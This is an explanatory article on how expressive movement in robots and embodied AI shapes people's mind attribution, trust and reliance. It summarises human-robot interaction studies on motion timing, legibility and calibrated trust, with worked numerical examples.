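# Expressive movement in embodied AI and its effect on user trust and reliance

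## What expressive movement is, and how trust and reliance are measured

Expressive movement is movement by a robot or other embodied machine that conveys an apparent state, such as attention, hesitation or pleasure, whether or not the machine has a corresponding internal state. Researchers in human-robot interaction study it because it may lead people to like the machine more, think it more capable, or act on its advice more readily. Each of these effects needs its own kind of measurement.

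In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) showed 40 people recruited online a small robot arm lifting a cup from a table and carrying it to where a person could take it. The arm followed the same path in four versions, fast and slow, with and without a stop partway, and participants rated it on seven-point scales. The stop made the arm seem less competent and less confident, and its motion less natural. A faster arm looked somewhat more confident but hardly more competent. In an earlier round, 61 people each judged eight of twenty timings and described the robot in their own words, which included "cautious", "hesitant" and "indecisive".

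### Functional and expressive movement

Embodied AI is an AI system that acts through a physical body, such as a humanoid, a robot dog, an arm or a motorised lamp. Functional movement is the movement the system needs to complete its physical task. Expressive movement can be a gesture (a discrete act such as a nod or a point), or it can be the way the system performs a functional movement.

Apple's researchers gave the distinction a mathematical form for a robot shaped like a desk lamp. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ELEGNT*, score a trajectory τ, the sequence of states through which the robot passes, in two ways. Functional utility, F(τ), counts the time steps that the robot spends in its goal state, for instance with its light on the right page. Expressive utility, E(τ), adds up over the same steps how well the robot communicates intention, attention, attitude and emotion. The robot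 should choose the actions that maximise

F(τ) + γE(τ)

where γ is the weight on expression. At γ = 0 only the goal counts, and the robot has no reason to do anything except get there. With γ above zero a detour can pay. Because F grows with every step spent at the goal, a pause of five steps on the way costs five units of F, and the robot should make it only if it adds more than 5/γ units of E.

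The formula organises the designers' thinking more than it controls the lamp. Researchers and animators refined the movements by hand and used design judgement rather than data to decide what counted as expressive. The 21 people recruited at Apple to rate videos of the lamp preferred the expressive version. But Hu and colleagues also propose measuring expressive utility (E) by users' perceptions, including trust. A robot could therefore score well on E by gaining more trust than its accuracy justifies, and F would not reflect the problem because it covers only whether the robot reaches its goal.

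A robot's expressive movements may convey information about its state or only appear to. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) aim to make a robot arm's approaches, pauses and retreats express how uncertain its perception is, so that a person nearby can tell whether it has settled on an action or is still gathering information. They add that an arm that always moves the same way may seem more certain and capable than it is, so plain movement isn't a neutral baseline. Hu and colleagues include light, bouncy movements to convey happiness, though they acknowledge that robots do not feel emotions as people do. These movements don't reflect any measured quantity. Legibility is a narrower concept, defined as how quickly and confidently an observer can infer a robot's goal from its movement.

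### The machines in question

Several kinds of expressive machine were on sale or close to it in late 2026. Autonomous sells Lamp, a jointed desk lamp with five motors and a camera, which the company calls "alive". Creative Bloq's *Meet Lamp* (2026) gives a price of $499 and describes how the lamp pauses before looking up, startles when something crosses its view and then slowly settles. The company says most of the development time went into this motion because it convinces people they are looking at a creature. A second firm is pursuing a similar lamp, LeLamp, according to BetaKit's *Human Computer Lab wants the next home robot to be more Pixar*. Apple's home robot, a screen on a swivelling arm, is still in development. Kanchwala's *Apple Is Developing A Miniature Home Robot With A Swivelling 9-Inch Screen* (2026) reports a 2027 target that could slip to 2028.

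Among larger machines, Unitree's first robot dog for consumers costs 43,900 yuan (about $6,150), and Global Times' *Unitree’s first consumer-grade robotic dog priced at 43,900 yuan* (2026) lists chatting, "playing cute" and dancing among the dog's attractions. UBTech, a Chinese company, says its lifelike companion humanoids recognise emotions, according to *China’s UBTech unveils eerily lifelike companion robots* (Mehrotra, 2026). Digital Journal's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) includes the marketing promise that the robot "will love you unconditionally". NEO, 1X's humanoid for household chores, costs $20,000, or $499 a month, according to the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). 1X has started full production and plans the first private deliveries by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid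 household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

### Trust, reliance and compliance

Trust is the attitude that an agent will help achieve a goal under uncertainty. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) repeats this definition, which much of the field takes from the automation researchers Lee and See. Reliance is the behavior of acting on what a robot says or does, so an observer can count it. A person may trust a robot but not rely on it because the job is easier to do alone, or may rely on it with little trust because there is no time to check.

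Researchers often treat compliance, or doing what a robot instructs or asks, as a behavioural sign of trust. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) questioned this in *More Than Trust*. They showed 46 people videos in which one of two robots, a semi-humanoid or a box on wheels, gave an instruction. They then asked why people would comply, whereas other researchers had asked whether trust was the reason. In a fire, 93% said they would follow the semi-humanoid and 79% the box. When the robot asked for an ID card, 25% said they would comply with the semi-humanoid and 38% with the box. Across this and two companion studies, people explained their choices by the situation, things they had seen in the media and details they had made up, as well as the robot's design. Some took smooth movement as a sign that "the robot knows what it is doing". Participants only said what they would do after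 watching a video, but their answers make it hard to treat compliance as a measure of trust alone.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the robot is at the task in hand. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter condition from the literature on automation, that the system's trustworthiness has to cause the trust. Suppose a robotic lamp is right nine times in ten and its owner trusts it about that much, but only because it nods attentively. The trust matches the lamp's reliability but isn't caused by it, so it would stay the same if the lamp became less accurate. The usual test is to change the reliability, hold everything else fixed, and see whether reliance changes. To isolate the effect of expression, an experimenter also has to vary the movement while reliability stays fixed.

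Poorly calibrated trust can lead to overreliance, where people follow a robot when it is wrong, or under-reliance, where they ignore it when it is right. Human-factors researchers call these misuse and disuse. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, notes that the field's objective is appropriate reliance and that trust is only a means to it.

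With machines that move expressively, it also matters whether trust is cognitive or affective. Cognitive trust is the belief that a robot is accurate and reliable, and affective trust is the feeling that it is caring and supportive. A robot that tilts its head while someone talks may gain a lot of affective trust without having given any evidence that it is accurate or reliable. People can also be fond of a robot without judging it reliable. For example, an owner can be very fond of a robot dog and still keep it away from fragile objects.

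### What the questionnaires ask

In the Godspeed questionnaires, in use since 2009, people rate a robot on scales between opposite words, such as machinelike and humanlike, unkind and kind, or incompetent and competent. The ratings yield scores for human-likeness, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. In the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), people rate how well each of 18 words, including "compassionate", "capable" and "scary", fits the robot. These ratings yield scores for warmth, competence and discomfort. Neither instrument is designed to measure trust, but both measure perceived competence, which is how able people judge a robot to be, not how well it performs.

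Trust questionnaires differ more than their names suggest. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses two, one with the question "What percent of the time was the robot reliable" and the other with the statement "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". Because the second scale treats movement as part of trust, smoothing an arm's motion can raise the robot's trust score without changing anyone's belief about its accuracy. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) uses a 12-item questionnaire for chatbots that includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity", so reporting only a total mixes the cognitive and affective strands of trust.

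*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) sorts the available measurement methods into questionnaires, behaviour (whether people delegate a task, how quickly they respond) and bodily signals such as heart rate and eye movements. Questionnaires cannot replace behavioural measures, because overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow. Measuring it requires giving people advice that the experimenter knows is wrong and recording what they do with it.

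### The hidden operator

Many robots cannot yet reliably do what an experimenter wants to test, so researchers often use a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants take to be autonomous. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues used this method to study whether believing that a robot is autonomous affects trust in it. Each of their 33 participants visited a house where Pepper, a humanoid robot, asked for help with a friend's cat. An operator controlled Pepper in every session, but about half of the participants believed that it acted alone, while the others had seen the control room.

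Participants who believed the robot was autonomous rated it as more sincere, 6.36 against 5.16 on average. The two groups did not differ significantly in any of the five recorded behaviours: showing an ID, filling the cat's bowl, playing Sudoku, asking the robot for help and dancing with it. This is weak evidence that ratings can change while behaviour does not. With groups of 16 and 17, even a difference of 81% against 65% in filling the bowl was not significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The difference in sincerity (p = 0.038) was one of seven comparisons on the two questionnaires and would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

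More generally, because the robot's reliability comes from a script and a human operator, a Wizard-of-Oz study can show how people react to a robot that appears to work, but much less about how they adjust to a real robot's mistakes. The method also depends on deception, which is why Fallahi and colleagues told participants the truth at the end. NEO also has a remote operator, but does not hide it. Owners can book a member of 1X's staff to guide the robot through a chore it does not know.

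### A worked example of reliance

In an invented example, two robots each give 20 pieces of advice, of which 14 are right and 6 are wrong. One robot moves expressively and the other stays still.

| | Expressive robot | Still robot |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 14) | 13 | 11 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 6) | 4 | 2 |
| Overreliance | 67% | 33% |
| Right advice refused | 7% | 21% |
| Good decisions (of 20) | 15 | 15 |

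A good decision means following right advice or refusing wrong advice. People made 15 good decisions with each robot, 13 + 2 with the expressive one and 11 + 4 with the still one, so an experimenter who counted only good decisions would find no effect. An experimenter who counted only how often people followed advice would find 17 against 13 and might report that expression increases trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* notes that researchers have linked this plain count both to calibrated trust and to appropriate reliance, although it cannot separate following right advice from following wrong advice. Neither count would show that overreliance, which is following wrong advice, doubled from 2 cases to 4.

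Whether the doubling matters depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If every error is equally harmful, the two robots do equally well, with five errors each. But for a robot that hands out medicines, following wrong advice might do five units of harm and refusing right advice only one. The expressive robot's users would then suffer 4 × 5 + 1 = 21 units of harm, and the still robot's users 2 × 5 + 3 = 13. In an evacuation, refusing right advice might be the more harmful error. With the weights swapped, the expressive robot's users would suffer less harm, 9 units against 17. Someone who followed every piece of advice would have made 14 good decisions, only one fewer than the users of either robot.

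### Three views of what expression does

Researchers who share these definitions still disagree about how expressive movement affects people. Some argue that it informs people by showing what a robot is about to do, and how sure it is, sooner than speech or a screen could. Others argue that it deceives people by displaying care, sincerity or feeling that the machine does not have, and that people act on this display. A third group argues that trust depends mainly on how often the robot is right, and that expression makes its errors more damaging.

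## How people see a mind in movement

All three views assume that people see something like a mind in the way a machine moves. Psychologists call this mind attribution, treating something as having mental states, and commonly divide it in two. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare a range of beings, including a robot called Kismet, on capacities such as feeling pain, wanting things and having goals. The answers fell along two dimensions, which *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues, 2020) calls agency (how able a being seems to act) and experience (how able it seems to feel). Someone who sees agency in a robotic lamp will expect it to plan and act, and someone who sees experience in it may hesitate to switch it off. Movement can suggest either one, but experimenters have often measured only agency or added the two together.

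### Shapes that hit, chase and hide

The classic evidence comes from *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), in which Heider and Simmel showed students a film of about two and a half minutes. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all without faces or limbs, move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel made the film by moving cardboard cutouts a little between exposures.

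They asked the first group, 34 women, simply to write down what happened. Thirty-three described living beings, nearly always people but birds in two cases, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fought over a woman, who escaped with one of them while the other smashed up the house. The one student who kept to geometrical terms still called the large triangle "he" near the end.

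Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36, to treat the figures as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive, a bully or something similar. A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied far more. One was about a prisoner and an executioner, and another was about parents quarrelling over a child. The shapes and their paths were the same in both versions, so the order of events must have produced much of the agreement among those who saw the film forwards.

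Heider and Simmel traced viewers' interpretations to specific timings and contacts. People see a hit when the large triangle rushes at the small one and stops on contact, and the small one immediately moves off in the same direction. When the scene is played backwards, the small triangle seems to hit the large one. Viewers can't tell from timing alone which thing is acting when two things touch and move together, as a triangle and the door do. Viewers always saw the triangle as pushing the door, which Heider and Simmel attributed to the triangle moving by itself elsewhere in the film while the door never did. They argued that if the door had moved alone and the triangle had not, people would have seen the door push the triangle.

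Shapes can also seem to affect each other without touching, and the one that moves first tends to look like the cause. In one scene the large triangle repeatedly approaches the disc, which darts to another corner before the triangle arrives. About 95% of the second group saw pursuit or aggression by the triangle. In the reversed film, only four people interpreted the scene, and three of them saw the disc as the instigator.

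The motives viewers saw depended more on the events around a movement than on the movement itself. When the disc entered the house, 33 of the 36 in the second group said it was seeking protection or getting away from the fight. A disc entering a rectangle does not look frightened on its own, but it does when two triangles are fighting next to it. The same should hold for a robot. A lamp that turns towards someone who has just spoken will look attentive, but the same turn in an empty room may look like a fault.

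The students all came from one women's college. The second group's answers were not spontaneous, because the instructions already treated the shapes as people. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* reports that many researchers kept using the original black-and-white film, so much later work depends on the timing of one short cartoon.

### One dot, and a dozen

The psychologists Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman reported in 2000 that a single dot can look alive, without any story, if it changes speed and direction once as it crosses a screen. The bigger the change, the more alive the dot looked. They asked people to imagine particles under a microscope and rate them from definitely not alive to definitely alive. The dot probably looks alive because nothing is pushing it, so it seems to move itself. If it turns just as it reaches a stationary rectangle, people tend to see a bounce,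 and the impression of life fades.

In a later study, *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, Tremoulet and Feldman (2006) raised and lowered ratings of animacy, the impression that a thing is alive, by changing the spatial context of its movement. The ratings rose and fell with how intentional the movement seemed. The researchers concluded that seeing a thing as alive involves, and may require, crediting it with some minimal mental capacity.

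Schultz and Bülthoff (2013), in *Parametric animacy percept evoked by a single moving dot mimicking natural stimuli*, put the impression under numerical control. Their dot moved like a fly exploring a room, like a leaf in gusts of wind, or like something in between, depending on one parameter, β, that ran from 0 to 1. Two of the weights in their equations show how it worked:

weight on smooth wandering = 0.61 + 1.22β

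weight on gusts = 1.1 − β

At β = 0 the weights are 0.61 and 1.1, so gusts blow the dot about, but at β = 1 they are 1.83 and 0.1, and the dot seems to steer itself.

In the first experiment, 56 adults watched 30 clips of each extreme, each lasting 3.3 seconds, and decided whether the dot was animate. Thirty-eight of them reliably judged the fly more animate than the leaf, five judged the leaf more animate, and 13 showed no clear difference. Intermediate values of β gave intermediate judgments. The effect shrank a little when people had to stare at the centre of the screen and shrank further when they had a second task, but it did not disappear, so the impression doesn't depend on careful inspection. The instructions also encouraged the impression by telling people that half of the objects were animate.

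In 1973 Gunnar Johansson attached 12 small lights to an actor's joints and showed that observers easily recognise a moving person from the lights alone. Psychologists call this kind of movement biological motion. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner summarise later findings in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*. People can tell a walker's sex and recognise individuals by their gait, and lights on dancers' joints can convey fear, anger, grief, joy, surprise and disgust. Viewers were recognising performed emotions, as they do with an animated lamp. Even when the lights are scrambled so that no body is visible, they look somewhat alive, which suggests that the movement of each light contributes to the effect.

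### Moving at a human pace

Speed affects how much mind people see in things. Morewedge and colleagues proposed that things seem to have the most mind when they move at about the speed of a person, and less when they move slower or faster. They first asked 240 people to rate 22 things, from rocks and sloths to hummingbirds and humans, on speed and on how much mind they seemed to have. The further something's speed was from a human's, the less mind people saw in it, with an average correlation between −0.44 and −0.63 in the three samples. These correlations don't isolate the effect of speed, because people already know a good deal about things like sloths and rocks.

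In their second study, Morewedge and colleagues showed 63 students nine short films. Four showed robots running, jumping, hammering a nail, or crossing a room or rough ground, and the others showed toy figures and a simple animation. They played each film at roughly the pace of a human walk, much slower or much faster. Students rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent each thing seemed, and gave the highest ratings at the human pace. Speed was associated with about 15% of the variation in ratings (η² = 0.15). Changing the playback speed also changed how fluid the movement was and how long the films lasted.

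The fourth study removed both problems. Ninety-four students watched a purple blob eat a stop sign, a car and a bicycle as it moved down a street. The blob moved identically in every version, and only the people behind it sped up or slowed down. The blob seemed most like it had a mind when its pace matched that of the people, but the effect was small (η² = 0.04, p = 0.05). Observers seem to judge pace relative to the people nearby, so the same robot arm might seem slow-witted in a busy kitchen and thoughtful in a care home.

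One of the three original researchers later helped challenge the interpretation. The questions in the original studies were all about desirable qualities such as intelligence, so a high score might mean only that people thought well of whatever moved normally. *Timescale Halo* (Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, 2014) tested this using videos from the earlier research that showed people walking down a street. In the study, 96 students rated each walker on eight good traits and eight bad ones, including "scheming" and "deceptive", which require a mind as much as being clever does.

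People rated walkers at a normal speed higher on good traits, at an average of 4.59 out of 7, than slow walkers (4.24) or fast walkers (4.12). They rated them lower on bad traits, at 3.92, compared with 4.21 for slow and 4.46 for fast walkers. This doesn't fit the idea that a normal pace makes people seem to have more mind, which should have raised both sets of ratings. How much people liked the walker accounted statistically for 22% of the link between unusual speed and good traits, and for 63% of the link with bad ones.

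Individual traits are more informative for designing a robot's movement. Slow walkers seemed much lonelier than those walking at normal speed (5.31 against 4.00) and much more patient than fast walkers (5.07 against 3.02). Slowing a movement down therefore suggested particular mental states, some flattering and some not, rather than simply making the walker seem to have less of a mind.

Hernandez and colleagues studied only human walkers and say their account may not extend to robots. But viewers of the robot films in the earlier research were asked the same kind of favourable questions, so those results could also reflect a halo effect. The speeds were also extreme. The slow films ran at less than half the human pace, sometimes at a fourteenth of it, and the fast ones at 2.5 to 8 times that pace. Household robots will mostly differ from each other in speed by much less.

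### Arms, delays and gestures

With robots, the effect of movement also depends on the body. In *Effects of form and motion on judgments of social robots' animacy, likability* (Castro-González, Admoni and Scassellati, 2016), people played ten rounds of tic-tac-toe against Baxter, an industrial robot. Some players saw only one arm, with the rest of the robot hidden by a curtain, while others saw two arms, a torso and a head. The arm moved either smoothly and directly or along disjointed, roundabout paths. Baxter's software produced the movements, and a hidden operator only started each game and signalled when the player's turn was over.

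Smooth movement made the robot more likeable in either form. It made the robot seem more alive only when people could see its human form, and also made the robot more disturbing in that form.

This is hard to reconcile with the cardboard triangles, which had no body and still seemed alive. Perhaps most of the robot's apparent animacy came from the game, since an opponent that takes turns and tries to win shows goals however its arm moves. Castro-González and colleagues had also programmed Baxter to cheat once in every session, because they feared that a robot that merely played would get uniformly low ratings for animacy. Earlier experiments at the same laboratory had shown that people find a cheating robot more lifelike, and a follow-up had traced this to the cheating itself rather than the extra movements that went with it. People may judge a robot's animacy more by what it does in pursuit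 of an apparent goal than by how gracefully it moves.

The emotions people see in a robot's movement seem to depend less on its body than how lifelike the movement looks does. Castro-González and colleagues describe an experiment in which Martin Saerbeck and Christoph Bartneck varied the acceleration and curvature of movements by a cat-like talking head and a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner. Both properties changed the emotion people saw, in much the same way for the two machines. If emotion does depend less on the body, designers can reuse an emotional movement on a different robot with more confidence than a lifelike one.

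People also react to a mismatch between how a body looks and how it moves. Ayse Saygin and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched a human, an android with a lifelike body, and a plainly mechanical robot perform actions. The android, which looked human but moved mechanically, produced a distinct response. Saygin's team interpreted this as the brain's reaction to a failed prediction, and linked it to the uncanny valley, the unease that almost-human things can cause. A mismatch may also explain why smooth movement made Baxter more disturbing, since lifelike movement doesn't fit a body that is visibly a machine, even with its head and torso showing.

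People also respond to irregularity in a robot's timing. Human reaction times vary within a certain range and with a characteristic distribution. Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022), in *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, used this variability in a nonverbal Turing test. Participants worked in pairs. One watched iCub, a humanoid robot, press buttons and judged whether it was controlled by a program or by their partner in another room. When the program was in control, the robot's reaction times stayed within the human range but were not distributed as a human's would be.

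According to the magazine Inverse, observers were right half of the time when the program controlled iCub and more often when a person did. Ciardo and colleagues say the program passed their test, and it did in the sense that observers took it for a person as often as not when it was in control. But they gave that answer more often when a person was pressing the buttons, so they detected some of the difference. The range of the delays may be enough to suggest a human, while their exact distribution gives a weaker clue. Observers were asked whether a human was controlling iCub, so they could get every answer right without thinking that iCub itself had a mind.

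Gestures that accompany speech can make a robot seem more humanlike while making it less useful as a source of instructions. *To Err is Human(-like)* (Salem, Eyssel and colleagues, 2013) compared a humanoid robot that gave people instructions by speech alone with one that added matching gestures and one whose gestures partly contradicted its words. People found the gesturing robot more humanlike and more likeable. Salem's team had written in an earlier paper, *Effects of gesture on the perception of psychological anthropomorphism*, that gesture also changes the mental models people form of a robot. In the 2013 study, the effect was strongest when the gestures partly contradicted the speech, even though people then performed the task worse. A questionnaire about humanlikeness would score that as an improvement.

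### With the robot in the room

Much of this evidence comes from people watching screens. Wallkötter and colleagues were studying how a robot's introduction and its behaviour combine, but their study also became an unplanned test of whether screen results hold in person. They used NAO, a small humanoid robot, and a questionnaire on which participants rated mental capacities from 1 ("not capable at all") to 5 ("extremely capable"). The questionnaire combined agency and experience into one score.

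In the first experiment, 77 people recruited online saw a picture of NAO with one of two descriptions, which gave the same facts but differed in how strongly their wording suggested a mind. In the second, 62 people online watched videos of NAO playing the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between poles. The "social" NAO waved, nodded, scratched its head as if thinking, looked back and forth between the player and the puzzle, said "we" and said that it enjoyed the game. The "non-social" NAO only pointed, looked at the puzzle and stated facts. In the third, 99 students at Uppsala University read one of the descriptions and then played the puzzle with a real NAO that behaved in one of the two ways.

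| What varied | Where people met NAO | Less mind suggested | More mind suggested | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Picture online | 2.14 | 2.79 | 0.76 |
| Behaviour | Video online | 1.79 | 2.39 | 0.82 |
| Description | In person | 2.31 | 2.50 | 0.24 |
| Behaviour | In person | 2.31 | 2.50 | 0.24 |

The last two differences were calculated from the published averages and were not statistically significant. Neither the description nor the behaviour significantly changed scores on the Godspeed questionnaire or on a scale of moral concern for the robot.

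Wallkötter and colleagues considered several explanations. The online participants and the students were different people, but age, gender and familiarity with technology did not account for the result. The students had to divide their attention between the robot and the puzzle, but they had read the description before the game began, and those who took longer over the game did not rate the robot's mind differently. Wallkötter and colleagues prefer the explanation that a real encounter offers many more clues to a robot's mind than a picture or a clip, so each clue counts for less. They proposed this only after seeing the results and call it tentative.

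The results give some support to a related idea, that a robot's physical presence raises its score and so leaves less for gestures to add. The non-social NAO scored 2.31 in person, almost as much as the social one on video (2.39).

Behaviour may still have an effect in person. With about 50 people in each group, a difference of 0.24 is compatible with no effect and with one of about 0.6. When Wallkötter and colleagues pooled their experiments, they could not establish that the effects were smaller in person (p = 0.069 for the description and 0.107 for behaviour), and they suggested that a proper test would need more than 200 people. The online results have weaknesses too. In the second experiment, 170 of the 232 people who completed the survey failed an attention check, so the result comes from the unusually attentive quarter who passed. The social robot also spoke differently, so the share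 of the 0.82 due to movement is unknown.

The most favourable version shown on video averaged 2.39, well below the middle of the scale. By contrast, Heider and Simmel's students readily wrote about rage and love, but they were telling a story, while the online participants were answering direct questions about what a machine can do.

### Belief, or a way of speaking

People can say that a robot is curious or nervous without believing it, because words for mental states are a compact way to describe movement. Heider and Simmel's students did not think that a triangle wanted anything. One insisted that the action took place on a two-dimensional surface, and then told a melodrama about a "villain" and a "sweet circle". Heider and Simmel used the same kind of language in their own list of scenes, where the triangles fight and one of them wins. They explained that a purely geometrical description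 would be too complicated and hard to understand.

Convenience can't be the whole explanation, however. *Causes and consequences of mind perception (2010)* gives the example of a car that seems mindless while it responds predictably, but seems to have a mind of its own when it lurches forward under braking. The paper argues that mental states are often the best available explanation for things that behave independently. It also reports that people use such explanations more when their attention is occupied; adults under mental load, for instance, are more likely to say that the sun shines in order to nurture life. If mental language were a deliberate figure of speech, people should use it less when they are busy, so it looks more like a quick first interpretation that they correct if they have time. A household robot will often move about while its owner is busy with something else.

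A quick interpretation may also persist after people learn that it is wrong. People who know that two lines are equal can still see one as longer, and viewers who know that the shapes are cardboard still see a chase. Such judgments show how something looks. Ratings of how capable a robot is of feeling pain may show the same thing, or what people believe about the robot, or, as the work on walking speed suggests, how much they like it. A questionnaire alone can't separate these. The difference should show when acting on the impression has consequences, as when people have to decide whether to follow the robot's advice or whom to blame for its mistakes.

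Sometimes people do form a definite belief. In November 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng presented a humanoid robot called IRON, which walked so fluidly that some viewers online suspected there was a person inside. The company responded by cutting open the covering of one of its legs on stage to show the machinery. We can't tell from online comments what share of viewers had doubts or how seriously they held them. But those who suspected a person had drawn a testable factual conclusion from the way the robot walked. Their belief was about a hidden human rather than a machine with a mind, much like the judgment that Ciardo and colleagues asked of the people watching iCub.

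## The case that expressive movement helps people understand a machine

Researchers who think expressive movement informs people point out that a robot's movement makes an impression whether or not anyone designed it to. An arm carrying a cup has to take some path at some speed, and people will read something into both. Zhou and colleagues therefore want robots to control what their timing already expresses by accident. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, add that as robots become more capable, they may unintentionally lead people to overestimate them. On this view, designers should make the impression match the robot's real goal, confidence and limits.

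Most of the experiments test whether people interpret the movement as the designer intended. Few connect the movement to anything the robot has measured. The claim that expressive movement helps people understand a machine needs both kinds of evidence.

### Moving so that people can guess the goal

The most developed research is on how movement conveys a robot's goal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Predictable motion is what someone who already knows the goal would expect, while legible motion reveals the goal to someone who doesn't know it. If a robot reaches straight for the right-hand one of two cups that stand close together, its motion is predictable, but for much of the way an observer can't tell which cup it is reaching for. Swinging out to the right is less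 predictable, but it soon shows that the robot is probably reaching for the right-hand cup.

The mathematics appears in full in a later paper by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. They assume that observers expect a robot to prefer cheap paths, where C is the cost of a path. After watching the hand travel from its start S to a point Q, the observer weighs each possible goal G by how efficient it would be to go there through Q:

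P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

Here P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and V(Q, G) is the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G. The legibility of a whole movement is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal G* along the way:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early on, for instance the time remaining, so a path scores well if it makes the goal clear soon.

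Suppose the cost in the formula is the length of the path, as in *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020), and each 10 cm counts as one unit. The cups stand 40 cm ahead of the hand, 10 cm to either side. On the straight path to the right-hand cup, the hand is 5 cm right of centre when it is 20 cm ahead. It is then 20.6 cm from the right-hand cup and 25 cm from the other, so the observer gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.44), or 0.61, that the hand is reaching for the right-hand cup. If the hand instead swings out to 15 cm right of centre, it is still 20.6 cm from the right-hand cup but 32 cm from the other, and the probability rises to 0.76. This detour makes the path 11% longer.

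The cost of the path so far is the same whichever cup the robot wants, so it cancels out when the imaginary observer compares the two. The observer therefore never penalises a detour, and a program that maximises legibility can always gain a little more by swinging out further. Real people would start to think that the robot was broken or wanted neither cup. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited the cost of the path and tested seven limits on videos of a moving dot, with usable answers from 297 people. Viewers guessed the goal sooner and more accurately as the limit rose to 40, but not beyond that. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the path with the limit at 40 were more confident in their guesses than those who saw it at 320, and less likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither object.

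The main test compared a predictable path with a legible one for a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people, some to rate how well each path matched their expectations and others to stop a video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score that rewards early correct answers, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would average 2.5. The kind of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores. One reason may be that the formula depends on what observers expect, and their expectations differ. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, each imagined a different path. One expected the hand to come from above, and another expected it to push against the second object.

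Legible motion may bring larger benefits when people work beside a robot than when they watch a video. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested it in a physical task that people and a robot did together, and reports better performance, more fluent teamwork and higher ratings of trust and comfort. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) lists further studies that link legible motion to trust, comfort and a feeling of safety. Engineers have since produced legible motion with reinforcement learning and generative models. *Through the Clutter* (2024) summarises a comparison of ten methods, which found that one by Bodden and others worked best.

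Knowing where a robot's arm is going is a better reason to trust it than liking the way it nods. But it doesn't show whether the arm should be going there. If a robot reaches for the wrong medicine, making its target clear only gives the person beside it more time to object, though that time could be important.

### Twenty ways to hand over a cup

Unlike Dragan and Srinivasa, who changed the path, Zhou and colleagues kept the path fixed and changed only when the arm reached each point on it. They made 20 timings by combining two overall speeds with five patterns of change (steady, speeding up, slowing down, faster in the middle, slower in the middle), each with and without a complete stop. They avoided random timings because nearly all would have looked erratic.

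In the experiment with fast and slow arms, confidence was the only rating that depended on both speed and stopping. Stopping lowered it more than speed raised it (F = 45.6 against 10.8; F compares the difference between averages with the scatter in the ratings). Participants said the arm seemed to be "planning" when it stopped, as if it was uncertain or trying to locate something. A faster arm also made the cup's contents seem lighter, although a robot arm needn't slow down for a heavier cup. Stopping didn't affect how heavy the cup seemed.

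Another 40 people compared the patterns of changing speed. The more often the speed changed, the less competent, confident and natural the arm seemed. Slowing down was rated best of the four patterns on everything except weight, where the patterns did not differ. Several participants said the arm was slowing to hand over the cup smoothly. If that is why they liked it, a change of speed hurts the arm's ratings less when people can see a reason for it.

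### A model of the observer

These results describe particular timings, and a robot needs to predict how people will interpret a new one. Zhou and colleagues treat the observer as asking which kind of robot would have moved like this. In their model a robot's confidence is the precision of its estimate of the world, written τ, which is one divided by the variance. The robot starts with precision τ₀ and adds to it by observing on the way:

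τ_f = τ₀ + Σ Δt × τ_obs / (1 + r|v|)

Each time interval Δt adds precision, but less when the arm's speed v is high. The observer expects the robot to balance finishing quickly against gaining knowledge, so a timing that lasts T seconds has a penalty C = kT + 1/τ_f, where τ_f is the final precision. The observer also expects timings with a lower penalty to be more common, with probability proportional to exp(−λC). A simpler version of the model, in which speed did not affect the quality of observation, could not explain the effect of stopping because timings with and without a stop lasted equally long.

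Suppose, for example, that τ_obs = 1, r = 100, k = 0.6 and λ = 2, and that the robot can choose between only two timings, both of which turn a joint through 2 radians in 4 seconds. A confident robot starts with precision 1 and an unsure one with 0.5, and the observer initially thinks them equally likely.

| | 4 s at 0.5 rad/s | 3 s at 0.667 rad/s plus a 1 s stop |
|---|---|---|
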